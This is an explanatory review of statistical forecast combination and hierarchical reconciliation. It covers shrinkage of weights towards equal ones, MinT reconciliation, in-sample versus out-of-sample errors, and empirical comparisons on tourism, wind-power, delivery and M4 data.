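In Zou and colleagues' simulations, looser limits usually gave lower forecast errors. Using both limits did better than using none when the predictors had extreme values and the models had some predictors in common. But the simulations used 10,000 observations, which leave little estimation noise for the limits to remove, so they provide little evidence of how the limits would perform for a forecaster with only 20 past errors to learn from.

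Requiring the weights to sum to one also avoids a source of persistence in the combined forecast's errors, as Diebold pointed out in 1988. If the weights sum to 0.9, the combined forecast omits a tenth of the outcome, so a tenth of any persistence in the series carries over into its errors.

Requiring the weights to sum to one can also make the combined forecast less accurate. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* gives an example in which the outcome is the sum of two independent signals and noise, each with a variance of 1, and each of the two base forecasts captures a different signal. The best weights are 1 and 1, which give an error variance of 1.0. If the weights must sum to one, equal weights are best, and the error variance is 1.5.

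### Equal weights as a prior belief

Bayesian methods derive the pull from a prior belief about the weights. In 1990 Diebold and Peter Pauly centred that belief on equal weights and combined it with the regression estimates. They used a prior that Arnold Zellner had proposed, in which the uncertainty about the weights is g times the sampling uncertainty of the estimates. The resulting weights have exactly the simple form above, with

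λ = 1/(1 + g).

If g is 1, the prior counts as much as the data and λ is 0.5. If g is 4, λ falls to 0.2. Diebold and Pauly took an empirical Bayes approach, using the data to set the strength of the prior.

Diebold and Shin (2018), in *Machine Learning for Regularized Survey Forecast Combination*, call a closely related method egalitarian ridge regression. It adds a penalty proportional to the sum of squared differences between the weights and 1/m. Zellner's prior pulls every weight by the same proportion, whereas the ridge penalty pulls hardest where the data are least informative. If two forecasts are nearly identical, for example, past errors give little information about how to divide weight between them, so the penalty makes their weights similar without changing their total much.

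### Dropping some forecasts and averaging the rest

Pulling every weight towards 1/m keeps poor and redundant forecasts in the combination. Diebold and Shin therefore proposed first using a lasso to set some weights to zero, then using a second regression to pull the weights on the k remaining forecasts towards 1/k.

They tested it on one-year-ahead forecasts of euro-area GDP growth from the 23 most regular participants in the European survey. They learned weights from the latest 20 quarters, or fewer at the start, and evaluated the forecasts from late 2000 to the end of 2016. The table shows the root mean squared error, the square root of the MSE.

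| Method | Settings chosen | Average number of forecasters | Error | p-value against simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | None needed | 23 | 1.50 | – |
| Egalitarian ridge | With hindsight | 23 | 1.50 | 0.87 |
| Two-step method | With hindsight | 3.0 | 1.40 | 0.15 |
| Best average of up to six | In real time | 1.8 | 1.44 | 0.27 |
| The same, also choosing the window | In real time | 1.4 | 1.38 | 0.11 |

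Even with hindsight, the best ridge penalty was so strong that it reproduced the simple average. The two-step method did better only because it dropped forecasters. After the first step, it was again best to make the remaining weights equal.

This led Diebold and Shin to a simpler method, the "best average of up to six". It is a version of the subset averaging that Elliott and Liao studied, limited to groups of six or fewer and to the past 20 quarters. It kept about 60% of the improvement that the two-step method achieved with hindsight. The version in the last row also uses past performance to choose how many quarters to look back, up to 40.

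None of these improvements is statistically significant at the 5% level. The real-time results also benefit from some hindsight, because Diebold and Shin chose to average a few forecasters after seeing that this worked in the same 65 quarters.

One of the three forecasters the lasso selected most often had the second-worst overall record of the 23. A forecaster with a poor record can still be useful if their errors offset those of the others, but with only 20 quarters of data, the selection may also reflect noise.

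*Linear Hybrid Shrinkage of Weights for Forecast Selection and Combination* proposes another method that combines the two steps. It selects forecasters with information criteria, then pulls their weights towards equality and the other forecasters' weights towards zero.

### Entering the simple average as a candidate

The choice of method should take into account how much a combination could achieve. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian et al.) distinguishes two goals. In "combining for adaptation", one base forecast is already about as good as any combination, and the aim is to match it without knowing which one it is. In "combining for improvement", the forecasts contain different information, so the right combination can beat them all.

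Matching the best combination of forecasts involves more estimation error than matching the best single forecast. With m forecasts and T past errors, the unavoidable estimation error grows like log(m)/T for the best single forecast. For the best combination, it is about m log(1 + T/m)/T when T is larger than m². With five forecasts and 100 past errors, and ignoring constants, these are 0.016 and 0.15. A forecaster who aims for the best combination when one forecast is already close to ideal therefore takes on about ten times as much estimation error for no benefit.

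Qian and co-authors avoid having to choose between the goals by combining in two stages. The forecaster first makes three combined forecasts:

- the simple average;
- a regression combination, which aims for the best weights;
- a combination from AFTER, an algorithm that gives exponentially more weight to forecasts with better records and aims to match the best one.

A second round of AFTER then combines these three. If it combined only the simple average and the regression, its weight on the simple average would be λ. How far the weights are pulled towards equality therefore depends on how well the simple average has performed.

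The expected error of the two-stage combination provably exceeds that of the simple average by at most a constant divided by T. The same bound holds relative to the regression, and the bound relative to the best base forecast is a constant times log(m)/T. These bounds do not require unbiased forecasts or a stable process, but the constants could be large in a short record.

They tested the method on forecasts from 13 or 14 participants in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1968 to 1990, using regression to fill in missing forecasts. The table shows mean squared error relative to that of the simple average, averaged over horizons of one to four quarters.

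| Variable | Regression | Correlations ignored | AFTER | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP prices | 1.88 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| GDP growth | 1.64 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| Unemployment | 1.79 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The two-stage method kept AFTER's advantage for prices and avoided most of its loss for GDP growth. Ignoring the correlations was almost as good as the two-stage method and never worse than the simple average.

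### Choosing λ without leakage

A forecaster cannot choose λ by comparing squared errors on the data used to learn the weights. Restricted least-squares weights fit those data best by construction, so λ = 0 would always give the smallest error. The forecaster should not use the test period to choose λ either.

The solution is a second expanding window inside the table of stored errors. The forecaster learns weights from the first S rows, applies each candidate λ and records the squared error of the combination on the next row. The forecaster then adds that row and repeats the process. In pseudocode, for one-step errors in rows 1 to n:

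```
for s = S, S+1, ..., n-1:
    ŵ = learn_weights(E[1..s])
    for each candidate λ:
        w = λ/m + (1-λ)*ŵ
        loss[λ] += (w[1]*E[s+1,1] + ... + w[m]*E[s+1,m])^2

λ = the candidate with the lowest loss
ŵ = learn_weights(E[1..n])
final weights = λ/m + (1-λ)*ŵ
```

The forecaster does not have to refit any base models, because the stored errors are already out-of-sample. At horizon h, the loop scores row s + h instead of row s + 1 and stops at s = n − h. The forecaster can use the same loop to choose a threshold for negative weights, or the number of forecasts to keep.

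With 20 errors and S = 10, each λ gets ten scores. Setting aside the eight-quarter test period leaves 12 errors, so with S = 6 each λ gets only six scores.

Zou and colleagues propose a related way to choose between limits on the weights. They split the dates at random into three parts, then fit the base models on the first, learn the weights on the second and compare the lengths of the resulting prediction intervals on the third. With a time series, the forecaster should keep the three parts in date order, for the same reason that shuffled cross-validation is unsuitable.

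Choosing λ on the inner window tends to pull the final weights too strongly towards equal ones, because the inner weights are learned from fewer errors than the final ones. In the example, the best λ is 0.67 for weights learned from 10 errors and 0.50 for weights learned from 20.

### The cost of estimating λ

A larger problem is that ten scores are too few to distinguish one λ from another reliably. In the example, the expected advantage of λ = 0.5 over equal weights is 0.083. If the errors are normal and independent, the difference between their average squared errors over ten quarters has a standard deviation of about 0.35, about four times the expected advantage.

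A forecaster can instead estimate λ from a formula, which allows all 20 errors to be used. The squared distance between learned and equal weights, multiplied by the variance of the difference between the two forecasts' errors, has expected value G + C. Since G + C is the denominator of the best λ, a natural estimate of λ is C divided by the observed product, capped at one.

The next table shows how much each method adds to the optimal error variance of 3.33 for different optimal weights on A. It assumes that the learned weight is normally distributed with a standard error of 1/6, and that the forecaster knows C and the variance of the difference.

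| Optimal weight on A | Equal | Learned | λ fixed at 0.5 | λ estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.24 |

In the second row, which matches the 40-quarter example, estimating λ loses almost three quarters of the benefit of knowing the best λ. The fixed λ does better than the estimated one in the first three rows, even though the forecaster sets it without using the data. The estimated λ does better only when the optimal weights are far from equal, and in that case learned weights without any pull do better than both.

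Larger pools make it safer to estimate λ. A 1961 theorem by Willard James and Charles Stein implies that, with at least four forecasts and normal errors, weights shrunk using a similar estimate always have a lower expected squared error than unshrunk weights. Equal weights can still do better. With ten forecasts and 20 errors, the James-Stein formula reduces the amount added to the optimal variance from 1.50 to about 0.45, but equal weights add only 0.17.

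With a short record, it is therefore better to set λ using outside evidence. When no optimal weight is negative, Elliott and Liao's usual limit of 5% on the possible gain implies that λ for seven forecasts should be at least 0.53 with 100 past errors and at least 0.85 with 20. A forecaster who expects useful negative weights, or who knows that some forecasts are much worse than others, should choose a smaller λ.

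## In-sample and out-of-sample errors compared in reconciliation

Weights learned from in-sample residuals favour models that overfit, but how much this reduces accuracy depends on the models and the data. Reconciliation provides the most direct evidence. Its standard method learns weights from in-sample residuals, so researchers can switch to out-of-sample errors, change nothing else and compare the results.

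### Making forecasts add up

Suppose a retailer forecasts next month's sales as 105 for the whole country, 60 for the north and 40 for the south. The regional forecasts add up to 100, 5 short of the national one. Such gaps arise when separate models or teams produce the forecasts. Bottom-up reconciliation discards the national forecast and uses the sum of the regional ones instead, while top-down reconciliation discards the regional forecasts and splits the national one between the regions.

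Minimum-trace reconciliation (MinT), which Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman introduced in 2019, adjusts all three forecasts. Let ŷ be the column of base forecasts and W their error covariance matrix. The row C = (1, −1, −1) subtracts the parts from the total, so Cŷ is the gap. The reconciled forecasts are

ŷ − WC'(CWC')⁻¹Cŷ.

Actual sales always add up, so the gap consists entirely of forecast errors. CWC' is the variance of the gap, and WC' is the covariance of each forecast's error with the gap. MinT uses these to predict each forecast's error from the gap, as a regression would, and then removes the predicted error. If the base forecasts are unbiased and W is correct, no other linear method that keeps them unbiased gives a smaller sum of error variances. That sum is the trace of the reconciled forecasts' error covariance matrix, so the method is called MinT, short for minimum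 trace.

If the error variances in the example are 4 for the total and 2 for each part, and the errors are uncorrelated, the gap has a variance of 8. Reconciliation then lowers the total by 4/8 of the gap, to 102.5, and raises each part by 2/8 of the gap, or 1.25, to 61.25 and 41.25.

Now suppose the national model overfits, so that its in-sample residuals have a variance of only 1. The gap's variance then appears to be 5, so the total absorbs just 1/5 of the gap. The reconciled forecasts become 104, 62 and 42.

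| Method | Total | Parts | Sum of true error variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reconciliation | 105 | 60, 40 | 8.00 |
| Bottom-up | 100 | 60, 40 | 8.00 |
| Equal adjustments | 103.33 | 61.67, 41.67 | 5.33 |
| MinT, true variances | 102.50 | 61.25, 41.25 | 5.00 |
| MinT, total's variance taken as 1 | 104 | 62, 42 | 6.08 |

Using the mistaken variance loses about a third of the possible improvement. Adjusting every forecast by the same amount does better and requires no error estimates. If the residuals had understated all three variances by the same proportion, the reconciled forecasts would not have changed, because they depend only on the relative sizes of the variances.

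### Reconciliation as a set of combinations

This example can also be treated as an ordinary forecast combination. The retailer has two forecasts for the north: the direct forecast of 60, and an indirect one of 65, which is the national forecast minus the southern one. The direct forecast has an error variance of 2, and the indirect one has the sum of the national and southern error variances, 4 + 2 = 6. The errors of the direct and indirect forecasts are uncorrelated, so the formula from Bates and Granger gives the direct forecast a weight of 0.75, and the combination is again 61.25. If the national forecast's error variance appears to be 1 instead of 4, the indirect forecast's appears to be 3, the direct forecast's weight falls to 0.60 and the combination is 62.

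In *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that, in general, MinT is equivalent to a separate Bates–Granger combination for each bottom-level series, which combines the series' own base forecast with indirect forecasts derived from the totals. Evidence about the errors used in MinT is therefore relevant to combination weights, at least when the candidate forecasts share as many errors as these do.

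The equivalence also shows how many weights MinT has to learn. Each bottom-level series has one more candidate forecast than the hierarchy has totals. Australian domestic tourism, a standard test case, has 76 regions and 35 totals (27 zones, seven states and territories, and the country), so each region has 36 candidates. By Elliott and Liao's formula, learning 35 free weights from 168 monthly errors would raise the expected squared error by about 21%. If the first 60 months were used only to fit the base models, an expanding window would leave 108 errors, and the increase would be 32%.

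Forecasters therefore rarely use the unrestricted sample version of W. Spiliotis, Abolghasemi and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical forecast reconciliation with machine learning*, describe four common simplifications:

- ordinary least squares: all errors have the same variance and no correlation;
- structural scaling: there is no correlation, and each variance is proportional to the number of bottom-level series in the total;
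- variance scaling: the forecaster estimates the variances but sets the correlations to zero;
- shrinkage: the forecaster estimates both, then pulls the correlations towards zero.

Ordinary least squares and structural scaling do not need past errors, so overfitting cannot affect them. In the retail example, structural scaling assumes variances in the ratio 2:1:1, which happens to be correct.

Li and colleagues add penalties on the weights, including one that pulls them towards equality. Their methods were competitive with existing versions of MinT on electricity generation and labour force data.

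Carrara, Azzimonti and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the uncertainty on the covariance matrix for probabilistic forecast reconciliation*, also note that there is no standard way to estimate W beyond one step ahead. Wickramasuriya and co-authors assumed that the matrix for longer horizons is a multiple of the one-step matrix, so the multiple cancels out of the formula. This assumption fails if forecast errors grow much faster with the horizon for some series than for others.

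### The wind-farm study

Abolghasemi, Girolimetto and Di Fonzo (2024), in *Balancing Accuracy and Costs in Cross-Temporal Hierarchies*, directly compared in-sample and out-of-sample errors. They used data from 22 turbines at two British wind farms, which recorded power and wind speed every ten minutes from January 2020 to March 2021. The forecasts had to add up across turbines and time. For example, the six ten-minute forecasts within an hour had to sum to the forecast for that hour.

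The full hierarchy has ten time scales, from ten minutes to eight hours. Each eight-hour block contains 124 periods of various lengths, which makes 2,852 forecasts for the study's 23 series. Their covariance matrix has about four million distinct entries, far too many to estimate freely from a few hundred eight-hour blocks, so all the methods in the study simplify it.

The base forecasts came from linear regressions and from LightGBM, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Abolghasemi and colleagues estimated the covariance matrix once from in-sample errors and once from errors in a 92-day validation set, then reconciled the same base forecasts with each estimate.

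The table shows results for the LightGBM forecasts with all ten time scales. The scores are mean squared errors relative to a naive forecast, averaged over all series and time scales. Without reconciliation, the score was 0.932.

| Method | What it estimates from the errors | In-sample | Validation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural scaling | Nothing | 0.837 | 0.837 | – |
| Variance scaling | Variances | 0.884 | 0.869 | 1.7% |
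| Block-diagonal shrinkage | Variances, correlations between series | 0.892 | 0.855 | 4.1% |
| Autocovariance scaling | Variances, correlations over time | 0.883 | 0.832 | 5.8% |
| Partly bottom-up | Variances, correlations between series | 0.936 | 0.892 | 4.7% |
| Iterative | Variances, both sets of correlations | 0.893 | 0.825 | 7.6% |

The partly bottom-up method reconciles the ten-minute forecasts across turbines and then adds them up over time. The iterative method alternates between reconciling across time and across turbines until the forecasts add up in both directions.

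Using validation errors instead of in-sample errors improved every method that used errors. The gain was smallest for variance scaling, which ignores correlations, and largest for the iterative method, which uses the most correlations. The iterative method ranked fourth of the five with in-sample errors and first with validation errors. The partly bottom-up method was slightly worse than no reconciliation when it used in-sample errors.

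These gains look less impressive when compared with structural scaling, which scored 0.837. No method using in-sample errors beat that score, so a forecaster with only those errors would have done better to use structural scaling, which ignores them. With validation errors, two of the five methods beat it, and the better of the two, the iterative method, did so by only 1.4%.

Abolghasemi and colleagues also tried a smaller hierarchy with four time scales, from ten minutes to one hour. Using validation errors again improved all five methods, and three of them then beat structural scaling. But structural scaling did worse here than in the full hierarchy, scoring 0.882 instead of 0.837. Adding time scales therefore improved it by 5%, a larger gain than most of the other methods got from using validation errors.

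### Overfitting or timing?

The validation errors differ from the in-sample errors in timing as well as in whether the models had seen the outcomes. They come from October to December 2020, immediately before the final three months of data, while the in-sample errors cover a longer training period that includes spring and summer. If wind is harder to forecast in winter, or turbines' errors are more closely related then, the validation errors would be a better guide to the final three months even if no model overfitted. Abolghasemi and colleagues justify using validation errors mainly by the risk that future conditions will differ from past ones.

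The linear regressions help show how much overfitting matters. For ten-minute data, they have about 127 coefficients, and the first nine months of 2020 contain 39,456 observations. By the formula for optimism, 2σ²k/n, the in-sample error should be about 0.6% smaller than the error on new outcomes. For eight-hour data, with about 16 coefficients and 820 observations, the difference is about 4%. In the retail example, understating the total's variance by 4% would move its reconciled forecast only from 102.50 to 102.55.

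Yet the switch to validation errors helped the regressions almost as much as it helped LightGBM. The iterative method's score fell from 0.905 to 0.841 with linear regression, or 7.1%, compared with 7.6% for LightGBM. If overfitting were the main cause, LightGBM should have gained much more because it is more flexible. The calculation is only approximate, since overlapping errors at longer horizons make overfitting worse than the formula implies. But the similar gains suggest timing explains a large part of the difference.

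The forecast horizon may also contribute, because residuals from fitted models are usually one-step errors, whereas the study reconciled forecasts up to eight hours ahead, or 48 steps for the ten-minute series.

A cleaner test would compare errors from the same dates and horizons. The researcher would fit the models on all the data through December, keep only the residuals from October to December, and compare them with the validation errors for those months. Any remaining difference in accuracy would come from whether the models had been fitted to those outcomes.

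Forecasters are adopting validation errors even though that test has not been done. In 2024, Abolghasemi and colleagues wrote that using out-of-sample errors directly to estimate the covariance matrix was unexplored. Girolimetto, Rombouts and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Reconciliation in R*, call it common practice, but the example they cite is the wind-farm study. Their software, FoReco, takes the base forecasts and the errors as separate inputs, so a forecaster can reconcile the same forecasts with either in-sample or validation errors. Its default for least-squares reconciliation is ordinary least squares, which does not require any errors.

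### Learning to reconcile from an expanding window

Spiliotis and colleagues replaced MinT's formula with machine-learning models trained on out-of-sample forecasts. They fitted the base models with an expanding window and stored a one-step forecast of every series at each origin. They then used stacking, training a separate model for each bottom-level series to predict its actual value from the stored forecasts of the whole hierarchy. Finally, they gave these models the latest base forecasts and used bottom-up reconciliation, adding up the models' predictions to obtain the totals.

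The two learners tried were a random forest, which averages many decision trees, each grown on a random sample of the data, and XGBoost, which builds its trees in sequence, as LightGBM does. The comparison included MinT with structural scaling and MinT with shrinkage, which used in-sample residuals.

The first dataset contained 111 monthly series on Australian domestic tourism, covering 20 years. The base forecasts came from ARIMA models, which predict a series from its own past values and errors. The initial fits used 60 months, which left 108 rows for training the learners at the first evaluation and 168 at the last. The second dataset contained 120 weeks of sales for 55 breakfast products, each with a national total, two retailers and 12 distribution centres. Its base models also used prices. The learners had only 26 training rows at first and about 85 by the end.

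The next table shows errors averaged across the levels of each hierarchy. Both measures divide the forecast's error by the error from repeating the value from one season earlier, but the second gives more weight to large errors.

| Method | Tourism, absolute | Tourism, squared | Sales, absolute | Sales, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | 1.003 | 1.266 | 0.516 | 0.701 |
| MinT, structural | 0.948 | 1.195 | 0.552 | 0.739 |
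| MinT, shrinkage | 0.925 | 1.171 | 0.519 | 0.703 |
| Random forest | 0.920 | 1.159 | 0.449 | 0.668 |
| XGBoost | 0.920 | 1.157 | 0.455 | 0.711 |

For tourism, the learned methods were only about 1% better than MinT with shrinkage. For sales, the random forest reduced the absolute measure by 13% and the squared measure by 5%. XGBoost did almost as well on the absolute measure but was slightly worse than MinT on the squared one. Both learners learned from the same out-of-sample forecasts, so the choice of learner mattered as well as the choice of errors.

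In-sample residuals were also more useful here than at the wind farms. MinT with shrinkage beat structural scaling on both datasets, by about 2% for tourism and 5% to 6% for sales. ARIMA models usually have few coefficients, so their residuals may still indicate reasonably well which series are hard to forecast.

The study cannot show how much of the learned methods' advantage comes from the out-of-sample forecasts, because decision trees can also combine forecasts in nonlinear ways and correct persistent biases, which MinT cannot do. Testing MinT with a covariance matrix estimated from the stored expanding-window errors, and random forests trained on in-sample fitted values, would separate these effects.

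Burba and Chen come close to the second comparison, since they trained their neural network on in-sample forecasts. On quarterly Australian tourism data with 89 series, the network's mean absolute scaled error was 0.591, 6% lower than MinT's 0.630. This reduction is larger than the one Spiliotis and colleagues found for tourism, though the data and horizons differ. On electricity consumption, the other dataset where the network did significantly better, its error was only slightly lower, at 0.7038 compared with 0.7042 for MinT. A flexible reconciler can therefore beat MinT without out-of-sample training data.

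Spiliotis and colleagues also trained the learners only on one-step forecasts, but used them to reconcile tourism forecasts up to 12 months ahead. They kept to one step because longer horizons leave fewer training rows, which matters most for short series.

### Deliveries and bicycle rentals

Digital platforms have much longer records. *Cross-Temporal Forecast Reconciliation at Digital Platforms with Machine Learning* (Rombouts, Ternes and Wilms, 2024) extends the method of Spiliotis and co-authors to hierarchies that span both places and time scales. Its main dataset records half-hourly demand for a delivery service in 117 areas of London, with hourly and daily totals.

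They used a rolling window instead of an expanding one. For each week of the test, they fitted the base models on 20 weeks of data and forecast the following week. They did this four times, moving forward a week each time, and trained the learners on those four weeks of forecasts. The linear methods used in-sample residuals, so the comparison again changed both the reconciliation model and the type of error.

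The table shows the sum of absolute errors as a percentage of total demand. The base forecasts come from SARIMA, a seasonal version of ARIMA.

| Method | Areas, half-hourly | All London, daily |
|---|---|---|
| No reconciliation | 31.2 | 5.3 |
| Bottom-up | 31.2 | 12.9 |
| Best linear method | 30.1 | 11.0 |
| Random forest | 28.0 | 5.9 |
| LightGBM | 29.3 | 5.4 |
| XGBoost, default settings | 32.0 | 5.5 |
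| XGBoost, tuned | 27.9 | 5.7 |

For individual areas, the random forest was 7% better than the best linear method. With its default settings, XGBoost was worse than no reconciliation, but after tuning it was slightly better than the random forest. Tuning increased the time per model from one second to about ten minutes. Repeating it for every area in each of the 31 test weeks would take about 25 days on one machine.

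The linear methods have a more serious problem with daily demand. The direct forecast of London's daily demand was very good, with an error of 5.3%, but the sum of the half-hourly area forecasts was poor. Linear reconciliation moved the direct forecast most of the way towards that sum and doubled its error.

One likely reason is that in-sample residuals measure how well a model predicts the next half hour, while the platform needed forecasts for a week, or 238 half-hours. One-step residuals can make the half-hourly forecasts look far more reliable than they are a week ahead. The half-hourly errors also did not cancel when added up, so many of them must have had the same sign. Variance scaling across time ignores such correlations, and no version of MinT corrects a persistent bias. Week-ahead validation errors would have shown both the lower reliability at that horizon and the errors' failure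 to cancel.

Rombouts and colleagues also used naive base forecasts, which repeat the values from one week earlier. These already add up, so MinT leaves them unchanged whether it uses in-sample or out-of-sample errors. The random forest still reduced the half-hourly area error from 35.8% to 27.6%. This 23% reduction comes entirely from allowing the reconciler to change forecasts that already add up, which MinT cannot do.

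In Manchester, demand in some areas changed abruptly in mid-June 2023. Over the next month, the random forest and the best linear methods all had errors of about 80% for half-hourly area forecasts. From mid-July, the random forest's error fell to 42%, while the best linear method's was still 69%. By then, the random forest's four weeks of training forecasts all came from after the change, so it could learn how wrong the base forecasts were. The random forest's advantage was smaller on a scaled measure of error. As at the wind farms, recent errors helped for reasons unrelated to overfitting.

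Results for bicycle rentals in six areas of New York followed the same pattern as in London. With SARIMA base forecasts, the random forest's half-hourly error was 26.1%, compared with 31.7% for the best linear method. Using all ten time scales instead of three improved both the linear and the learned methods, as it did for wind power.

### Prediction intervals

In-sample residuals can give the right point forecasts but understate the uncertainty. If they understate every variance by 20%, MinT's point forecasts do not change, but its 95% prediction intervals become about 11% too narrow and contain the outcome only 92% of the time.

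Carrara and colleagues addressed a related problem, the noise in the estimated covariance matrix. Their method, t-Rec, starts with a prior estimate based on the residuals of naive forecasts and updates it with the base models' residuals. It then allows for the remaining uncertainty when calculating prediction intervals. MinT's intervals are always narrower than those of the base forecasts, whereas t-Rec's can be wider, especially when the base forecasts are far from adding up.

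On Swiss and Australian tourism data, MinT and t-Rec gave about equally accurate point forecasts, but t-Rec gave better intervals because it allows for noise in the covariance matrix. With 25 quarters of Australian data for fitting the models, MinT's 95% intervals contained 86% of the outcomes and t-Rec's contained 92%. With 55 months of data, the figures were 88% and 90%.

Part of the remaining shortfall could come from overfitting. t-Rec sets the weight on the prior by leaving out one residual at a time and measuring how well the others predict it. This tests the covariance matrix on residuals it has not used, but the base models were fitted to the outcomes behind all of the residuals. Carrara and colleagues did not test out-of-sample errors, which would avoid this problem but leave fewer observations for an already noisy estimate.

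### Evidence from plain combination

Direct comparisons of in-sample and out-of-sample errors seem to be rare outside reconciliation. The closest are Hansen's 2008 simulations and Hirano and Wright's tests of exponential weights, but both compare expanding-window errors with whole-sample criteria that include a penalty for overfitting, so they do not show how raw residuals would perform.

In the earlier example of models A and B, two nested regressions fitted to 50 observations, inverse-MSE weights based on raw residuals give an expected squared error of 1.200 if the predictors keep their values. This is 5% higher than the expected squared error with weights based on errors from new outcomes.

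The loss is much larger for weights that also use the covariance. Least squares on raw residuals puts all the weight on B, the larger model, and the expected error is 25% higher than with the best fixed weights. The pattern was the same on a smaller scale for the wind farms, where switching to validation errors helped least when the method used only variances.

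## How often do learned weights beat equal ones?

Estimating weights adds less error when there are more past forecast errors to learn from. An economist combining survey forecasts of GDP may have 40, while a retailer forecasting thousands of products can pool hundreds of thousands. Equal weights have performed best against learned weights on short economic series and much less well on large collections of series.

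### Short economic records

Stock and Watson's 2004 study covered output growth in the G7 countries, with quarterly data from 1959 to 1999 and up to 73 predictors per country. They made a separate forecast from each predictor and combined the forecasts in many ways. A predictor that worked in one country or decade often failed in another, and on average the individual forecasts did worse than a simple autoregression. The combinations often beat the autoregression, and the most successful ones, such as the mean, reacted least to the forecasts' recent performance. Wang and colleagues report that the mean also did better than the median.

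Unrestricted weights are unlikely to work well with a pool this large. Learning 72 free weights from 160 quarters of errors would raise the expected squared error by 45%, according to Elliott and Liao's formula.

In 2013 Véronique Genre and colleagues tested many methods on the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, including trimmed means, performance-based weights, least-squares weights and Bayesian shrinkage. Few beat the simple average for GDP growth or unemployment, but more did for inflation. Conflitti and colleagues also found a significant improvement for inflation in the same survey. But after allowing for the number of methods they tried, Genre and colleagues warned against expecting the improvements to last. If ten methods were no better than the average, and each had an independent 5% chance of looking significantly better, at least one would look better about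 40% of the time.

Elliott and Liao used the longer US survey, with forecasts of real GDP from 1968 to 2019. They took every group of three forecasters who had forecast more than 40 of the same quarters, which gave 6,648 groups. Equal weights did better out of sample in about half of the groups.

Learning two free weights from 40 errors adds about 5% to the expected squared error, so the even split suggests that the possible gain was often about that size. Equal weights won more often in Elliott's earlier test, which included shorter records. The 6,648 comparisons are far from independent, because as few as 36 people can form that many groups of three, and they were all forecasting the same variable.

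### The M4 competition

The M4 competition compared 61 methods on 100,000 series. One of them, FFORMA (feature-based forecast model averaging), learned its weights from many series at once. To build it, Pablo Montero-Manso and colleagues held out the last observations of each series, fitted nine standard methods to the rest and recorded each method's error on the held-out data. They then trained boosted decision trees to turn features of a series, such as the strength of its trend and seasonality, into nine positive weights that sum to one.

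FFORMA can therefore give every series different weights without estimating them from that series alone. A strongly seasonal series gets weights that worked for other strongly seasonal series. The trees minimise the weighted average of the methods' individual errors, so FFORMA's weights, like inverse-MSE weights, do not account for correlations between those errors.

FFORMA finished second overall, behind a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network. Wang and colleagues note that a median of four standard methods came sixth for point forecasts, and an equally weighted combination ranked third on the yearly series. FFORMA's overall error was only about 1% lower than that of the four-method median. The entries combined different base models, so their ranks do not isolate the effect of the weights.

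In *Generalized Gibbs Ensemble Weighting for Forecast Combination*, Nuthanakaluva and Nava K. (2026) used weights that fall exponentially as a model's past loss rises. They tested these weights on the M4 submissions and on traffic, electricity and solar data. The weights were competitive in several settings, but their performance relative to simple rules varied with the dataset, the horizon and how much the base forecasts disagreed.

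### Thirty-three methods on 50 datasets

Bosch and colleagues ran the largest direct comparison of combination methods, using 50 datasets with about 90,000 series and 110 million observations. The datasets covered subjects such as electricity, traffic, retail sales and disease. Every method combined the same 11 base models: three statistical models, five neural networks trained on each dataset, two tree-based models and the pretrained model Chronos-Bolt.

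For a horizon of H periods, the test period was the last H observations of each series. The combination methods learned from out-of-sample forecasts of the five validation windows of H observations just before the test period.

The 33 methods fall into eight categories:

- simple averages (the mean and the median);
- choosing the single base model with the best validation score;
- weights calculated from each model's validation score;
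- greedy selection, which repeatedly adds whichever model most improves the average, with repeats allowed;
- linear stackers, which choose weights to minimise the validation loss;
- nonlinear stackers, which use trees or neural networks to turn the base forecasts into a new forecast;
- choosing the single stacker with the best score on the last validation window;
- multi-layer stacking, which uses greedy selection to combine 14 other combination methods.

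The table shows each category's best method, with errors relative to the median of the base forecasts. Quantile loss scores forecasts of nine percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th. The point-forecast score is the mean absolute scaled error.

| Category | Methods tested | Quantile loss | Point-forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average (median) | 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Choosing one model | 1 | 1.001 | 1.026 |
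| Weights from validation scores | 3 | 0.963 | 0.989 |
| Greedy selection | 3 | 0.952 | 0.975 |
| Linear stacker | 18 | 0.947 | 0.975 |
| Nonlinear stacker | 4 | 1.011 | 1.033 |
| Choosing one stacker | 1 | 0.973 | 0.967 |
| Multi-layer stacking | 1 | 0.945 | 0.954 |

Learned linear weights reduced the quantile loss by 5.3% and the point-forecast error by 2.5%. Weights calculated from validation scores achieved more than two thirds of the reduction in quantile loss but less than half of the reduction in point-forecast error. Multi-layer stacking barely improved on the best linear stacker for quantiles but was clearly better for point forecasts. Multi-layer stacking includes the median among its 14 inputs, so it can fall back on a simple average where that works best, much like the two-stage method of Qian and co-authors.

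The best linear stackers were also among the simplest. For point forecasts, the best one applied the same set of non-negative weights, summing to one, to every series and horizon in a dataset. With 11 base models, that leaves ten free weights. For quantiles, the best one used a separate set for each of the nine percentiles, or 90 free weights in total.

The five windows supplied far more data than an economic survey does. The smallest dataset, eight series of hourly electricity demand, had 960 outcomes, and the monthly M4 series had 2.9 million. Learning ten free weights from 960 independent errors would add only about 1% to the expected squared error. The electricity errors are not independent, because they come from neighbouring hours and related series, but most of the other datasets had many times more outcomes.

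Even with abundant data, the nonlinear stackers did worse than the median on both measures. Each was the best of the eight representative methods on a few datasets but did poorly on others. A flexible stacker can overfit the validation forecasts, just as a flexible base model can overfit the original series.

### How consistent was the advantage?

A method can be more accurate on average and still lose on many datasets. Bosch and colleagues also calculated Elo ratings, a system from chess that summarises head-to-head results. The ratings imply that the best linear stacker beats the median on about 78% of datasets for quantiles and 72% for point forecasts, so the median would still win on about a quarter of new datasets.

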